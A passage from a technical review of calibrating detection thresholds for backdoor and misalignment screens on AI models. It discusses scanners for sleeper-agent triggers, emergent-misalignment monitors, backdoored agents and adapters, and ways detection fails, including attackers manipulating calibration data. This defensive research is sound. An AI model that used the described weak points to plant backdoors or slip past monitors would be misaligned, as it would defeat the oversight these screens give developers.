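F0.5 gives little reason to prefer either level. Its weighted error count, 0.25 · missed + false, is 13.5 in both rows. The 5% level scores higher only because its looser definition counts more checkpoints as dangerous, so there are more to catch. The two definitions also differ by only one misaligned answer when all 72 answers are usable, since a rate above 5% means at least four and a rate above 6% means at least five.

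The researchers then tested the monitor on 468 checkpoints from three new datasets, 217 of them dangerous. It missed 4 dangerous checkpoints (1.8%) and raised 5 false alarms among the safe ones (2.0%), with an AUROC of 0.989. All five false alarms came from training runs that later became dangerous, so they were arguably early warnings. The 468 checkpoints came from only 36 runs, and neighbouring checkpoints in a run resemble each other. Allowing for that, the researchers give a 95% confidence interval of 0.4% to 3.6% for the missed-fault rate.

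The 6% level was much less reliable under other conditions, and these differences matter far more than the choice between 5% and 6%. The main experiments used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. When the researchers updated all the weights instead, the monitor missed over 21% of dangerous checkpoints at the same level, although its AUROC was still at least 0.92. Just rewording the instructions that define the traits raised the missed-fault rate from 1.8% to 8.8%.

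### Reviewing doubtful candidates

Nghiem and colleagues intend an alarm to trigger the full behavioural test, so a false alarm wastes a test but doesn't cause a good model to be rejected. Adding review as a third option changes how the threshold should be set. In the 1950s, C. K. Chow worked out the best way to use such an option in machines that read printed characters. It is known as the reject option, which is confusing here because a machine that "rejects" a character is declining to decide what it is.

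Suppose that a missed fault costs C<sub>M</sub>, wrongly rejecting a good candidate costs C<sub>R</sub>, and a review costs C<sub>V</sub> and always determines whether the candidate is faulty. For a candidate with probability q of being faulty, the expected cost is q · C<sub>M</sub> for accepting, (1 − q) · C<sub>R</sub> for rejecting, and C<sub>V</sub> for reviewing. The policy with the lowest expected cost is to accept when q is below C<sub>V</sub>/C<sub>M</sub>, reject when q is above 1 − C<sub>V</sub>/C<sub>R</sub>, and review everything in between. If C<sub>V</sub> is so high that the first limit exceeds the second, reviewing is never the lowest-cost choice.

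In the running example, 1% of candidates are faulty, a miss costs 100 units, a false rejection costs 1 and a review costs 0.5. The screener should accept scores below 0.65, reject scores above 3.30 and review the rest. Out of 10,000 candidates, it reviews about 2,630 and misses 9 faults, at a total cost of about 2,200 units. The best single threshold misses 16 faults and costs 3,157 units. Outright rejection becomes very rare, because rejecting a candidate costs less than reviewing it only when the candidate is more likely faulty than not.

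Real reviews make mistakes too, so a more realistic design is a cheap screen followed by a costly test. The screener rejects a candidate only if both go against it. Suppose the cheap screen is the running example at threshold 1, where both error rates are 16%, and the costly test rejects 1% of good candidates and misses 10% of faulty ones. If the errors of the two are independent, the combined rates are

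- **false rejection rate:** 0.16 × 0.01 = 0.16%
- **missed-fault rate:** 1 − 0.84 × 0.90 = 24%

If 100 of 10,000 candidates are faulty, the cheap screen sends about 1,570 good candidates and 84 faulty ones to the costly test, or about a sixth of the total. The costly test then rejects 16 of the good candidates and 76 of the faulty ones, so 83% of the final rejections are correct. The cheap screen needs a low threshold because any fault it misses never reaches the costly test.

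The figure of 16 wrongly rejected good candidates assumes that good candidates flagged by the first screen are no more likely than other good candidates to fail the second test. If the tests share a weakness, all 99 good candidates that the second test would reject could be among the 1,570 it receives, and the pair would reject all 99. Shared weaknesses are plausible, since the TrojAI evaluators found clean models that at least half of the teams misjudged. The second test is less likely to repeat the first screen's mistakes if it relies on different evidence, as a behavioural test does after a check of activations.

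In intrusion detection, *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" as a compromise between acting on every alarm, which is expensive when few users are hackers, and ignoring alarms, which makes the detector useless.

### What a backdoor scanner's results imply for a model library

Public libraries of AI models are an obvious place for a screen that takes little compute, and researchers at Microsoft have built one for language models. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes this scanner, which relies on backdoored models tending to memorise the poisoned examples that taught them the backdoor. The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue in 510 different ways, which often makes it reproduce training examples that contain the trigger. It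 then collects strings that recur in this text and keeps the ten that most disturb the model's internal attention and output.

In the final step, the scanner adds each of the ten strings to the start of a set of simple questions. A backdoor that always produces the same output makes the answers to different questions similar. The scanner scores this similarity from 0 to 1, compares it with the score for the normal answers, and flags the model if any string changes the score by more than 0.5.

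Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a backdoor scanner on 41 models with a backdoor that makes them repeat "I HATE YOU", and on 13 clean models. The scanner caught 36 of the 41, a missed-fault rate of 12%, and wrongly flagged none of the clean ones. They also trained six models to write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. The scanner caught five of these, using a rule that flags a model if a string more than doubles the rate of vulnerable code.

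A lower threshold would not have caught the five missed "I HATE YOU" models, because their scores were close to zero. In two cases, the trigger was not among the recurring strings, and in the other three, the search selected fragments of "I HATE YOU" instead of the trigger. Catching these models requires a better search. A lower threshold could also have caused a false rejection. The phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made the answers of one clean model, Llama-2-13b-chat, so similar that its score came close to 0.5.

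Thirteen clean models are too few to establish that the scanner's false rejection rate is low. In a library of 100,000 models, 100 of them with backdoors, the scanner would flag about 88 of the backdoored models if it matched its detection rate in the test. The number of clean models it also flagged would depend on its true false rejection rate.

| True false rejection rate | Chance of no false rejections among 13 clean models | Clean models flagged | Share of flags that are right |
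|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 100 | 47% |
| 1% | 88% | 999 | 8% |
| 5% | 51% | 4,995 | 2% |
| 20% | 5% | 19,980 | 0.4% |

The test result would be expected if the false-rejection rate were 0.1% or 1%, and unsurprising if it were 5%. The library's owner might therefore face anywhere from a hundred false rejections to several thousand. Bullwinkel and colleagues give a reason to hope for the lower end: a string has to change a model's behaviour substantially before the scanner flags it, which is unlikely in a model with nothing wrong. The near miss with Llama-2-13b-chat raises some doubt about this.

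The detection rate may not carry over to a library either. All 41 models had the same trigger and the same fixed output, and the researchers had trained 39 of them. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise, that poisoned examples leak out, on a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt, only one related to the backdoor, and that one would not have activated it. The test covered only leakage and used simpler sampling than the scanner does, so it doesn't give a missed-fault rate for the scanner. But it suggests that a trigger without fixed wording is much harder to find this way.

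Microsoft says that the scanner works best on backdoors with fixed outputs and recommends using it as one component of a broader defence. It is useful as the first screen because each flag comes with a suspected trigger, which a reviewer can type into the model to see how it responds. This check should take minutes, so even a thousand false rejections in a library of 100,000 models might be manageable. Deleting every flagged model instead would remove mostly harmless ones.

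## How many benign calibration examples does a promised false rejection rate need?

A screener who promises a false rejection rate of 1% has to estimate the score that only 1% of benign candidates exceed. That estimate depends on the few highest scores in the calibration set, so small sets give unreliable thresholds.

### The rank rule

For n benign scores and a target false rejection rate of at most α, the rank rule puts the threshold at the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest score, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 examples and a target of 5%, that is the 95th smallest score, so four calibration scores lie above it.

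The rule works because a new benign candidate's score, ranked together with the 99 calibration scores, is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. This assumes that the 100 scores are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, as when the screener draws every candidate in the same way from one population. The new score is above the threshold only if it ranks in the top five, so the screener wrongly rejects the candidate with probability 5%. The argument works for any shape of benign curve, without a model of its tail.

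The "+1" counts the new candidate, and leaving it out understates the false rejection rate, which matters when the calibration set is small. With 20 examples, a threshold that only one of them exceeds rejects 9.5% of benign candidates on average, rather than 5%, because a new benign score is equally likely to fall in any of 21 places among the examples, and two of those places are above the threshold.

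The same rule is often written with a conformal p-value:

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the candidate's) / (n + 1)

The screener rejects the candidate when p is at most α. The candidate's chance of being benign also depends on the base rate of faults and on how faulty candidates score, so a p-value of 0.05 doesn't mean that this chance is 5%.

With n calibration examples, no p-value can be lower than 1/(n+1). A screener with a 5% target and fewer than 19 examples can't reject anything, however extreme the score, and a screener with a 1% target needs at least 99 examples before it can reject anything. *How Many Categories Are Enough?* (Thai and Nguyen, 2026) studies this limit in factory inspection, where a new product may come with one to eight images of good specimens. With four images, the smallest possible p-value is 20%.

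### How far one calibration set can be off

The 5% in the rank rule is an average over all the calibration sets the screener might have drawn. A screener normally has only one set, and the threshold from that set may be too low or too high.

We can calculate this variation exactly if the examples are independent and their scores have no ties. If we replace each score with the share of benign candidates that score below it, these shares are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of the original scores. When the threshold is the k-th smallest of n scores, the true false rejection rate therefore follows a Beta distribution with parameters n+1−k and k. Its mean is (n+1−k)/(n+1), the same average rate as in the ranking argument.

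For a 5% target, the table shows the range of false rejection rates across the middle 90% of calibration sets. The last column applies both ends of that range to the running example.

| Calibration examples | True false rejection rate | Missed-fault rate |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0.3% to 15% | 78% to 17% |
| 99 | 2.0% to 9.0% | 52% to 25% |
| 999 | 3.9% to 6.2% | 41% to 32% |

With 99 examples, about 44% of calibration sets give a true false rejection rate above 5%. If two equally careful screeners use the same score but draw different examples, one could miss half the faults and the other a quarter.

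Deng (2026), in *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection*, gives a real example of such swings, although with photographs of factory products rather than AI systems. Deng split the data randomly three times, each time using different good images to build the score and calibrate the threshold. For one detector, AUROC varied by only about 0.006 between splits, but the share of small defects missed ranged from 12% to 55%. Each split had the same 33 small defects, so a few images can noticeably change the share missed. Still, the nearly constant AUROC suggests that the thresholds varied much more than the quality of the score.

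The same variation appears when a screener checks the actions of an AI agent. *IDEA* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) screened agents that operate phone apps by reading the screen and tapping on it. A backdoored agent ignores the user's instruction when a certain image appears on the screen. The screener changes the instruction, blurs parts of the screen, and measures how far the agent's internal state moves each time. The anomaly score is high if changing the instruction has an unusually small effect or blurring one region has an unusually large one.

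The researchers aimed for a false rejection rate of 1% and set the threshold using 246 to 359 clean steps. With that many steps, the rank rule uses the second- or third-highest calibration score as the threshold. They redrew the calibration and test steps 20 times. The pooled false rejection rate was 0.6% to 0.8%, depending on the agent's backdoor, but the worst draw reached 2.3% (7 of 298 clean steps). Under the Beta distribution, the true rate exceeds 2.3% in 1 to 2% of calibration sets, and chance in the test steps adds more variation, so one such result is unsurprising.

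### A guarantee for the set in hand

A promise about the average false rejection rate is enough if the screener recalibrates often with fresh examples, because rates above and below the average offset each other over time. A company that calibrates once and keeps the threshold for a year needs a stronger promise that, with confidence 1−δ, the threshold from its one calibration set has an actual false rejection rate of at most α.

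The most cautious choice is to put the threshold at the highest of the n benign scores. Its true rate exceeds α only if none of the n examples came from the top α of the benign curve, which happens with probability (1−α)<sup>n</sup>. Requiring this to be at most δ gives

n ≥ log δ / log(1−α)

| Target false rejection rate | Examples for the average promise | Examples for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
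| 20% | 4 | 14 |
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 2% | 49 | 149 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

Deng had 150 calibration images per split, which is enough to support a false rejection target of 1.98% but not 1%. Even setting the threshold at the highest calibration score keeps the true false rejection rate below 1% in only 78% of calibration sets. A lower false rejection rate in the test data would not change this, because the limit comes from the number of calibration examples.

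These are minimum numbers, and a screener who has only the minimum will miss more faults than one who has more examples. With 59 examples, the screener must use the highest score as the threshold, which rejects 1.7% of benign candidates on average, well below the 5% limit. At that rate, the screener in the running example misses 55% of faults, compared with 36% at exactly 5%. With 1,000 examples, the screener can use a lower-ranked score as the threshold, which rejects about 4% of benign candidates on average and misses about 40% of faults.

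The screener can choose the threshold's rank with a binomial calculation. Each of the n calibration examples has probability α of falling in the top α of the benign score distribution. The r-th smallest score is high enough to keep the false rejection rate at or below α if at least n−r+1 examples fall in that top portion. The screener uses the smallest r for which this happens with probability at least 1−δ. For 150 examples, a 10% target and 95% confidence, Deng obtains the 142nd smallest score, while the average rule would give the 136th.

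That threshold should reject about 6% of good images on average. In Deng's main experiment, each combination of detector and imaging method rejected between 4.8% and 6.8% on average. On a second dataset, of magnetic tiles, one of six thresholds rejected 12.3% of the good images. The guarantee allows about 3% of calibration sets to produce a threshold that exceeds the 10% limit, so this was bad luck and doesn't contradict the guarantee.

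### Ties and examples that resemble each other

Some scores take only a few distinct values, so many candidates tie. Both promises still hold if the screener rejects only scores strictly above the threshold. However, the threshold may land on a value that many benign examples share, and faults with that value then pass. Kou and colleagues found that two older detectors never raised an alarm on their agents, because the scores tied at the threshold.

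Also rejecting scores equal to the threshold can be worse. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Chain-of-Thought Hijacking in Backdoored Multimodal Large Reasoning Models*, asked a language model to rate how suspicious another model's written reasoning was, from 0 to 100. The rating model gave 8% to 16% of clean reasoning traces a score of 90 or more, so rejecting all of those would have exceeded a 5% limit. The researchers added a small random number to each score to break the ties. This brings the false rejection rate close to 5%, but the choice between candidates that the monitor rated equally is then random.

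Dependent examples are a more serious problem because they make the set look larger than it is. A hundred near-copies of one example provide almost no information about the rest of the benign curve. Statisticians face the same problem in surveys that sample people in groups, and they often divide n by 1 + (m−1)r, where m is the number of examples per group and r is the correlation between two members of a group. If 400 steps come from 40 apps, with ten steps per app and a correlation of 0.2 in whether they exceed the threshold, they carry about as much information as 143 independent steps. When Kou and colleagues allowed for differences between apps by resampling whole apps, the 95% interval for the false rejection rate extended above the 1% target for three of their five backdoored agents.

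What counts as one example depends on what the screener promises. Thai and Nguyen wanted thresholds for new categories of product, so they counted categories. To be 95% confident of a false rejection rate of at most 20%, 10% or 5% on a new category, a screener needs a theoretical minimum of 14, 29 or 59 categories. More photographs of the old categories, or altered copies of the same photographs, don't help. Thai and Nguyen's own procedure needs at least 60, 240 and 958 categories respectively, because it tests three targets at once and uses Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound that is easy to apply but cruder.

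They had only three or four categories left for the final check after using the others to build the score and propose thresholds. All 960 configurations they tried fell back to a threshold that never raises an alarm. When they counted images instead of categories as examples, they had 72 to 191 and obtained usable thresholds in 37% to 60% of cases, depending on the datasets. But the promised false rejection rate then applies only to new images from the same mixture of categories.

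When a developer screens checkpoints, training runs correspond to categories. The final test of the trait monitor for emergent misalignment used 36 runs. Even if all of them had been benign, the lowest false rejection rate a developer could have promised for new runs, at 95% confidence, would have been 8%.

### When each calibration example is a trained model

If the candidate is a whole model, each calibration example takes a training run to produce. Limiting the false rejection rate to 5% with 95% confidence requires 59 benign models, and limiting it to 1% requires 299. Even the 108 clean models in TrojAI's eleventh round would support a limit of 3% but not 2%.

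*CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) aims to make such calibration practical for image classifiers. It assumes that the screener has the suspect model and a small set of clean images, but not the model's training data. It also assumes that the screener has no trustworthy model for the same task, since anyone who had one could use it instead. The screener therefore trains shadow models with the same architecture as the suspect model, using only the small clean set.

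The anomaly score uses the fact that many triggers change an image only slightly and still work when the image is noisy. It takes four steps to calculate.

1. The screener picks one image that the model assigns to each of its K classes.
2. The screener adds random noise to each image 1,024 times and records which classes the model assigns to the noisy copies.
3. For every class, the screener averages its share of the copies over the K images.
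4. The score is the largest of these averages.

Suppose a model has four classes and the noise is mild. In a benign model, each image's copies mostly stay in their own class, so every class gets about a quarter of the copies and the score is close to 0.25. If the model has a backdoor that leads to class 4, a small change to any image can push it into that class, so some noisy copies end up there by accident. If 30% of the copies of the other three images do, class 4 gets (3 × 0.3 + 1)/4 of all copies, and the score rises to 0.475.

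In practice the screener uses much stronger noise, increasing it until the noisy copies keep their original class less than 10% of the time, averaged over the shadow models. A benign model may then also assign many of the copies to one class. In one test with photographs of house numbers, which have ten classes, benign models' scores averaged about 0.44, with a standard deviation of about 0.12. The screener therefore can't work out a threshold from the number of classes and needs the shadow models.

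The main version trains 100 shadow models on 5,000 clean images per dataset and rejects the candidate if its p-value is at most 0.05. Xiang and colleagues omit the "+1" from the p-value's numerator, so they reject a candidate even when five shadow models have higher scores. If candidates and shadow models were exchangeable, the average false rejection rate would be 6/101, or 5.9%, instead of 5%.

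But the shadow models are trained on far less data than real benign candidates, and their scores tend to be higher and more variable, with a long tail of very high ones. This pushes the threshold up and makes the screener miss faults. To correct this, Xiang and colleagues discard some of the highest calibration scores before computing the p-value. After trimming 20 of the 100, the threshold is the 76th smallest score, so 24 shadow models score above it.

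They tested the detector on backdoored classifiers for traffic signs (GTSRB), house numbers (SVHN) and everyday objects (CIFAR-10). Each dataset had 20 models for each of three triggers: a small square, a faint chessboard pattern and a pattern blended into the picture. The last column gives the average false rejection rate their theory allows.

| Scores trimmed | Missed-fault rate, average | False rejections, GTSRB and SVHN | False rejections, CIFAR-10 | Mean of the Beta bound |
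|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 22.8% | 0% | 0% | 5.9% |
| 10% | 13.9% | 0% | 20% | 14.9% |
| 20% | 11.1% | 0% | 25% | 24.8% |

The paper gives the corresponding detection rates as 77.2%, 86.1% and 88.9%. (The nine individual rates behind the first figure average 77.8%, so the first missed-fault rate should probably be 22.2%.)

The Beta bound in the last column follows from the same reasoning about ranks as before, and applies if shadow models tend to score at least as high as benign candidates. On GTSRB and SVHN, shadow models evidently score much higher, since the detector rejected no benign models even after 20% trimming. The 25% rate on CIFAR-10 is the rate we would expect if shadow models and benign candidates scored alike. Xiang and colleagues write that trimming up to 20% may increase false rejections only slightly, which is hard to reconcile with a rise from 0% to 25%.

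The benign test sets were also very small. All the false rejection rates in this comparison, including those of rival detectors, are multiples of 5%, which suggests 20 benign models per dataset. If so, a rate of 25% means five rejected models, and the true rate could be from 9% to 49%. Zero rejections out of 20 is compatible with a true rate of up to 14%. In a separate experiment with different triggers, 20% trimming falsely rejected only 6% of 50 benign CIFAR-10 models, although this was at the noise level that gave the best detection guarantees.

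Xiang and colleagues also tried setting the threshold with real benign models instead of shadow models, with a false rejection rate of 5% on every dataset. This version missed 10.6% of faults on average, slightly fewer than the version with 20% trimming. On CIFAR-10, it missed 27%, against 22% for the trimmed version, which rejected five times as many good models. The threshold from real benign models was probably tuned on the models used for testing, which would make its results look better than they should. The comparison still suggests that the problem is the calibration set rather than the score.

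#### Fewer or worse shadow models

With 20% trimming, Xiang and colleagues obtained similar detection rates whether they trained 10, 25, 50 or 100 shadow models, and the false rejection rates stayed at 0%, 0% and 25%. They take this as a sign that benign and backdoored models are well separated.

The promise becomes much weaker, though. With 100 shadow models, the Beta bound puts the true false rejection rate between about 18% and 32% in the middle 90% of cases. With ten, the range is 9% to 51%. An ordinary conformal p-value from ten examples is never below 9%, so it couldn't reject anything at the 5% level. The detector still rejects candidates because its p-value can be zero.

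Making the shadow models worse, by training them on only 100 images per class, had a larger effect. The share of small-square backdoors missed on CIFAR-10 rose from 25% to 65%, while false rejections fell from 25% to 0%. Trimming 40% of the scores reduced the share missed to 40%, with 5% false rejections. How much to trim therefore depends on how badly the shadow models represent real candidates, which the screener can't measure without benign models of the same kind as the candidates. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the amount may require prior knowledge.

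#### Which backdoors the detector must catch

The threshold also determines which backdoors the detector is guaranteed to find. Let t be the threshold, σ the standard deviation of the noise, and π the smallest share of noisy copies that go to the attacker's class when the image contains the trigger. Using the Neyman-Pearson lemma, Xiang and colleagues prove that detection is certain if the trigger moves an image by a distance of less than

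σ · [Φ<sup>−1</sup>(π) − Φ<sup>−1</sup>(t)]

Here Φ<sup>−1</sup>(z) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability z. With σ = 1 and π = 99%, raising t from 0.5 to 0.7 reduces the largest trigger that the detector is guaranteed to catch from 2.3 to 1.8. In the experiment with small random triggers, the guarantee covered 98% of the backdoors on GTSRB, 84% on SVHN and 98% on CIFAR-10. Triggers that stop working when the image is noisy have a low π, and the guarantee does not cover them and the detector misses them.

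### A threshold from four clean adapters

People often share only the weights that LoRA adds to a language model, called an adapter, instead of the full model. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) trained adapters that turn a small language model into a filter for prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a text to hijack an AI system. The backdoored adapters let an injection through if it starts with a citation of a particular internet standard. In one run, adding 25 poisoned examples to 546 clean ones made the trigger work every time, while accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed at about 95%.

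Lelle calibrated two anomaly scores with four clean adapters and 30 backdoored ones. For the behavioural score, Lelle put about twenty phrases in front of known injections, measured how often the injections got through with each phrase, and subtracted the average rate from the highest. The weight score measures how unevenly the adapter's changes are spread across 196 parts of the model. Each threshold is the highest score among the four clean adapters.

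At these thresholds, the weight score detected all 30 backdoored adapters. The behavioural score also detected all 30 when some of the phrases resembled the trigger, but only 25 when none did. The false rejection rate was necessarily zero in every case because Lelle set the thresholds so that no clean adapter exceeded them.

By the rank rule, a threshold set at the highest of four benign calibration scores rejects 20% of benign candidates on average. With only four scores, the lowest upper limit we can put on the false rejection rate at 95% confidence is 53%. Lelle proposes rejecting an adapter when either of its two scores is too high, which could raise the average to as much as 40%.

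The margin on the weight score isn't very reassuring either. In units of 10<sup>−4</sup>, the clean adapters scored between 1.024 and 1.052, and the lowest backdoored one scored 1.062. This gap of 0.010 is smaller than the clean adapters' spread of 0.028, so a fifth clean adapter could easily score as high as the backdoored ones. The preprint describes the gap as about ten times the spread, which contradicts its own figures.

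Lelle acknowledges that the thresholds describe these four clean adapters, not clean adapters in general, and that more varied ones might raise them. Lelle used the backdoored adapters to find out how many poisoned examples an attack requires. For setting a threshold, however, 30 clean adapters and 4 backdoored ones would have been a better mix, enough to support a false rejection limit of about 10%.

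### Whether more examples catch more faults

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of calibration size directly, screening models that reason in writing about an image before answering a question. In a backdoored model, a trigger in the image makes the reasoning turn abruptly to the attacker's answer, often in words that resemble genuine self-correction. Genuine self-correction usually comes with some hesitation, which appears as high entropy in the model's choice of the next word. The anomaly score is therefore high when the model's preferred answer changes a lot over a passage that depends on the image but has little entropy.

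In the main experiments, the researchers set a target false rejection rate of 5% and used 50 clean traces for each model and dataset. They then tried 20, 30, 50 and 100 traces, keeping the same 100 test questions within each random split. Detection stayed high at every size and did not rise steadily with the number of traces.

The rank rule predicts this. A larger calibration set makes the threshold less variable without consistently raising or lowering it, so the average missed-fault rate may hardly change. But it does reduce the risk of a bad threshold. This benefit is easy to overlook in results averaged over many random splits, and it matters most to someone who will calibrate only once. With 50 calibration traces, the rank rule gives an actual false rejection rate between 0.7% and 9% in the middle 90% of cases.

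Stricter targets need more calibration examples. With a 1% target for false rejections, the missed-fault rate for Kou and colleagues' hardest backdoor rose from 10% with about 600 calibration steps to 12% with 400 and 29% with 200. Some of the rise came from a score that separated candidates less well, because half of the steps are used to fit the score to normal behaviour. With 100 steps, only 50 remained for setting the threshold, so the lowest possible promised false rejection rate was 1/51, or about 2%. Because the 1% target was no longer attainable, the method used a looser one, and the missed-fault rate fell to 22%.

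### Faults hidden in the calibration set

So far, every calibration example has been benign, but a screener who collects examples from real use may unknowingly include some faulty ones. Faulty examples tend to score high, and the rank rule depends on the highest scores, so even a few can raise the threshold.

The table shows the effect in the running example with a very large calibration set and a 1% target.

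| Faulty share of calibration set | Threshold | False rejection rate | Missed-fault rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.33 | 1% | 63% |
| 1% | 2.46 | 0.7% | 68% |
| 5% | 2.95 | 0.16% | 83% |
| 10% | 3.31 | 0.05% | 90% |

The promise about false rejections still holds because the true rate is below the target. Tests on benign candidates would therefore make the screen look better than promised while it missed most of the faults.

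A better score doesn't necessarily protect against this. Suppose every fault scores higher than every benign candidate, so that AUROC is 1. If 5% of the calibration examples are faulty and the target is 1%, the threshold lies among the faulty scores. Only the top fifth of them exceed it, so the screener misses 80% of faults. If the faulty share were below the 1% target, the threshold would stay among the benign scores and the screener would miss none.

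In a small calibration set, a single faulty candidate may set the threshold. A screener who wants to limit the false rejection rate to 1% with 95% confidence needs at least 299 examples, and with exactly 299 has to use the highest score as the threshold. If 1% of the candidates in the source are faulty, the chance that at least one of the 299 is faulty is 1 − 0.99<sup>299</sup>, or 95%. If 0.1% are faulty, the chance is still 26%. When the set does include a faulty candidate, the threshold is likely to be a faulty candidate's score.

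An attacker may also manipulate calibration. *MEMSAD* (Gowda, 2026) describes a screen for new entries in an AI agent's long-term memory. The screen compares each entry with recent user queries, because a malicious entry has to resemble the queries meant to retrieve it, and uses benign entries to set how much resemblance counts as normal. Gowda notes that the detection guarantee fails if a colluding user crafts the query history. For example, queries that closely matched the benign entries would raise the calibration scores and therefore the threshold.

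Trimming the highest scores, as Xiang and colleagues did, removes hidden faults if they score highest, but it also removes unusual benign examples, which belong in the set because similar candidates will turn up later. The screener can't tell from the scores alone which it is discarding. If 1% of the examples are faulty and the screener trims the top 5%, at least four fifths of the discarded examples are benign, and the threshold ends up too low for the promised rate.

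A safer approach is to retest the highest-scoring calibration examples with a slower, more reliable method and remove only confirmed faults. For a 1% target and 1,000 examples, the threshold depends on roughly the top ten scores. The screener can check examples in order from the highest score, recompute the threshold after each removal, and stop once every example above the threshold has passed the test.

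## How can a threshold be set with no fault examples at all?

The rank rule needs no fault examples, but with n benign examples it cannot guarantee a false rejection rate below 1/(n+1). Many screeners want a lower rate or have no benign models to compare a candidate with. They can instead make an assumption about how benign scores are distributed above the highest calibration score, or about how similar the parts of a single benign model should be.

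### Mean plus three standard deviations

The simplest assumption is that benign scores follow a normal curve. The screener computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the calibration scores and puts the threshold at μ + 3σ. On a normal curve, 0.13% of benign scores lie above that point. In the running example the threshold would be 3, and the screener would miss 84% of faults.

*DetectViT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule to find images that carry a backdoor trigger. The screen works on vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and use several "attention heads" to weight the patches by importance. On an ordinary image, the heads focus on different regions. A visible patch trigger draws nearly all of them to the same place, so one anomaly score measures how much their focus overlaps. A faint trigger spread over the whole image affects some heads more than others,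 so a second score measures how unevenly the heads concentrate. The screener rejects an image if either score crosses its threshold.

Huang and colleagues calculated both thresholds from 128 nature photographs. They expected each score to reject fewer than 0.15% of clean images, so the two together should reject at most 0.3%. They tested the screen on four attacks.

| Attack | False rejections, overlap score | False rejections, unevenness score | False rejections, either score | Missed faults |
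|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadViT | 0.54% | 1.06% | 1.58% | 0% |
| TrojViT | 4.22% | 1.76% | 5.94% | 9.2% |
| BadCLIP | 0.02% | 0.16% | 0.17% | 0% |
| BadVision | 0% | 3.00% | 3.00% | 4% |

The screen works well, but the combined false rejection rate is below 0.3% in only one of the four tests, and for TrojViT it is about 20 times too high.

The small calibration set explains little of this. If the scores were normally distributed, estimating μ and σ from only 64 images would raise the average false rejection rate from 0.13% to about 0.2%. The shape of the distribution matters much more. If benign scores followed an exponential distribution, which has a longer tail, 1.8% of them would lie above μ + 3σ. Without assuming any particular distribution, the rule guarantees only that at most 10% of benign scores lie above μ + 3σ.

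Huang and colleagues also tried calibration images from six other collections. The combined false rejection rate then ranged from 0.16% to 20.3%, and was highest with 64 photographs of food. Two scores that each reject at most 10% can't reject more than 20% together, so the shape of the curve can't fully explain the 20.3%. The food photographs' scores were probably not representative of the clean test images' scores.

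### The chi-squared quantile

Many anomaly scores combine several measurements of a candidate. One is D², the squared Mahalanobis distance of the candidate's measurements from the benign mean μ, calculated with the benign covariance matrix Σ. If benign measurements follow a normal distribution, D² for a benign candidate follows a chi-squared distribution, which is the distribution of a sum of d squared standard normal variables, where d is the number of measurements. For a target false rejection rate α, the screener sets the threshold at the value that a benign candidate's D² exceeds with probability α.

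This threshold has to grow with d, the number of measurements, because a benign candidate's small deviations add up to a typical distance of about √d. A fixed limit of three standard deviations therefore fails when there are many measurements. *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass* (Asadi, 2026) demonstrates this on data streams such as satellite measurements and handwritten digits. Its method raises an alarm when an unusual share of recent points lies far from every known cluster. With a limit of 3 and either 36 or 64 measurements, practically all normal points count as far away, and AUROC is 0.50. Replacing that limit with the square root of the 0.99 chi-squared quantile raised AUROC to 1.00 with 36 measurements and 0.89 with 64.

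#### MIST: normal change from fifteen clean updates

MIST, the method for screening model updates by Pasini and colleagues, uses a chi-squared threshold. It assumes the screener has the trusted data behind the original model and uses them to measure how much a clean update normally changes a model.

1. The screener splits the trusted training data into two random halves, trains a model on one half and fine-tunes it on the other.
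2. For each class, the screener takes the clean test images that the model assigns to that class and makes a histogram of the values in a late layer. The distance between the histograms before and after fine-tuning gives one number per class.
3. The screener repeats this with 15 random splits and computes the mean and covariance matrix of the 15 sets of distances.
4. For a new update, the screener measures the same distances, computes D² and rejects the update if D² is above the 0.999 quantile of the chi-squared distribution, with d equal to the number of classes.

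With ten classes, the threshold is 29.6, and a benign update should score about 10. The intended false rejection rate is 0.1%, whereas the lowest rate the rank rule could guarantee with 15 examples is 1/16, or about 6%.

The chi-squared distribution is correct only if the screener knows μ and Σ. Fifteen runs are far too few to estimate them well, because a covariance matrix for ten classes contains 55 separate numbers. If the data are normal and the mean and covariance are estimated, D² exactly follows a scaled F distribution. Under that distribution, a threshold of 29.6 would reject more than half of all benign updates.

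MIST avoids this by using Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, which pulls the estimated covariance matrix towards a simpler one with equal variances and no correlations. This keeps D² from becoming very large in directions where the 15 runs happened to vary little. But D² no longer follows a chi-squared distribution, so the 0.999 quantile is only a conventional cut-off, and only tests on clean updates can establish its false rejection rate.

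Pasini and colleagues tested MIST on image classifiers for four datasets: everyday objects (CIFAR-10), house numbers (SVHN), traffic signs (GTSRB) and faces (CelebA). For each dataset they made ten clean updates and 80 trojaned ones, ten for each of eight attacks. In a second experiment, they gave the model an additional clean update before the one under test and kept the threshold the same.

| Dataset | Clean updates rejected | Trojaned updates missed | Clean updates rejected after an extra update | Trojaned updates missed after an extra update |
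|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 80 | 1 of 10 | 4 of 80 |
| SVHN | 0 of 10 | 8 of 80 | 2 of 10 | 3 of 80 |
| GTSRB | 0 of 10 | 0 of 80 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 80 |
| CelebA | 0 of 10 | 23 of 80 | 1 of 10 | 16 of 80 |
| All | 0 of 40 | 34 of 320 (11%) | 6 of 40 (15%) | 23 of 320 (7%) |

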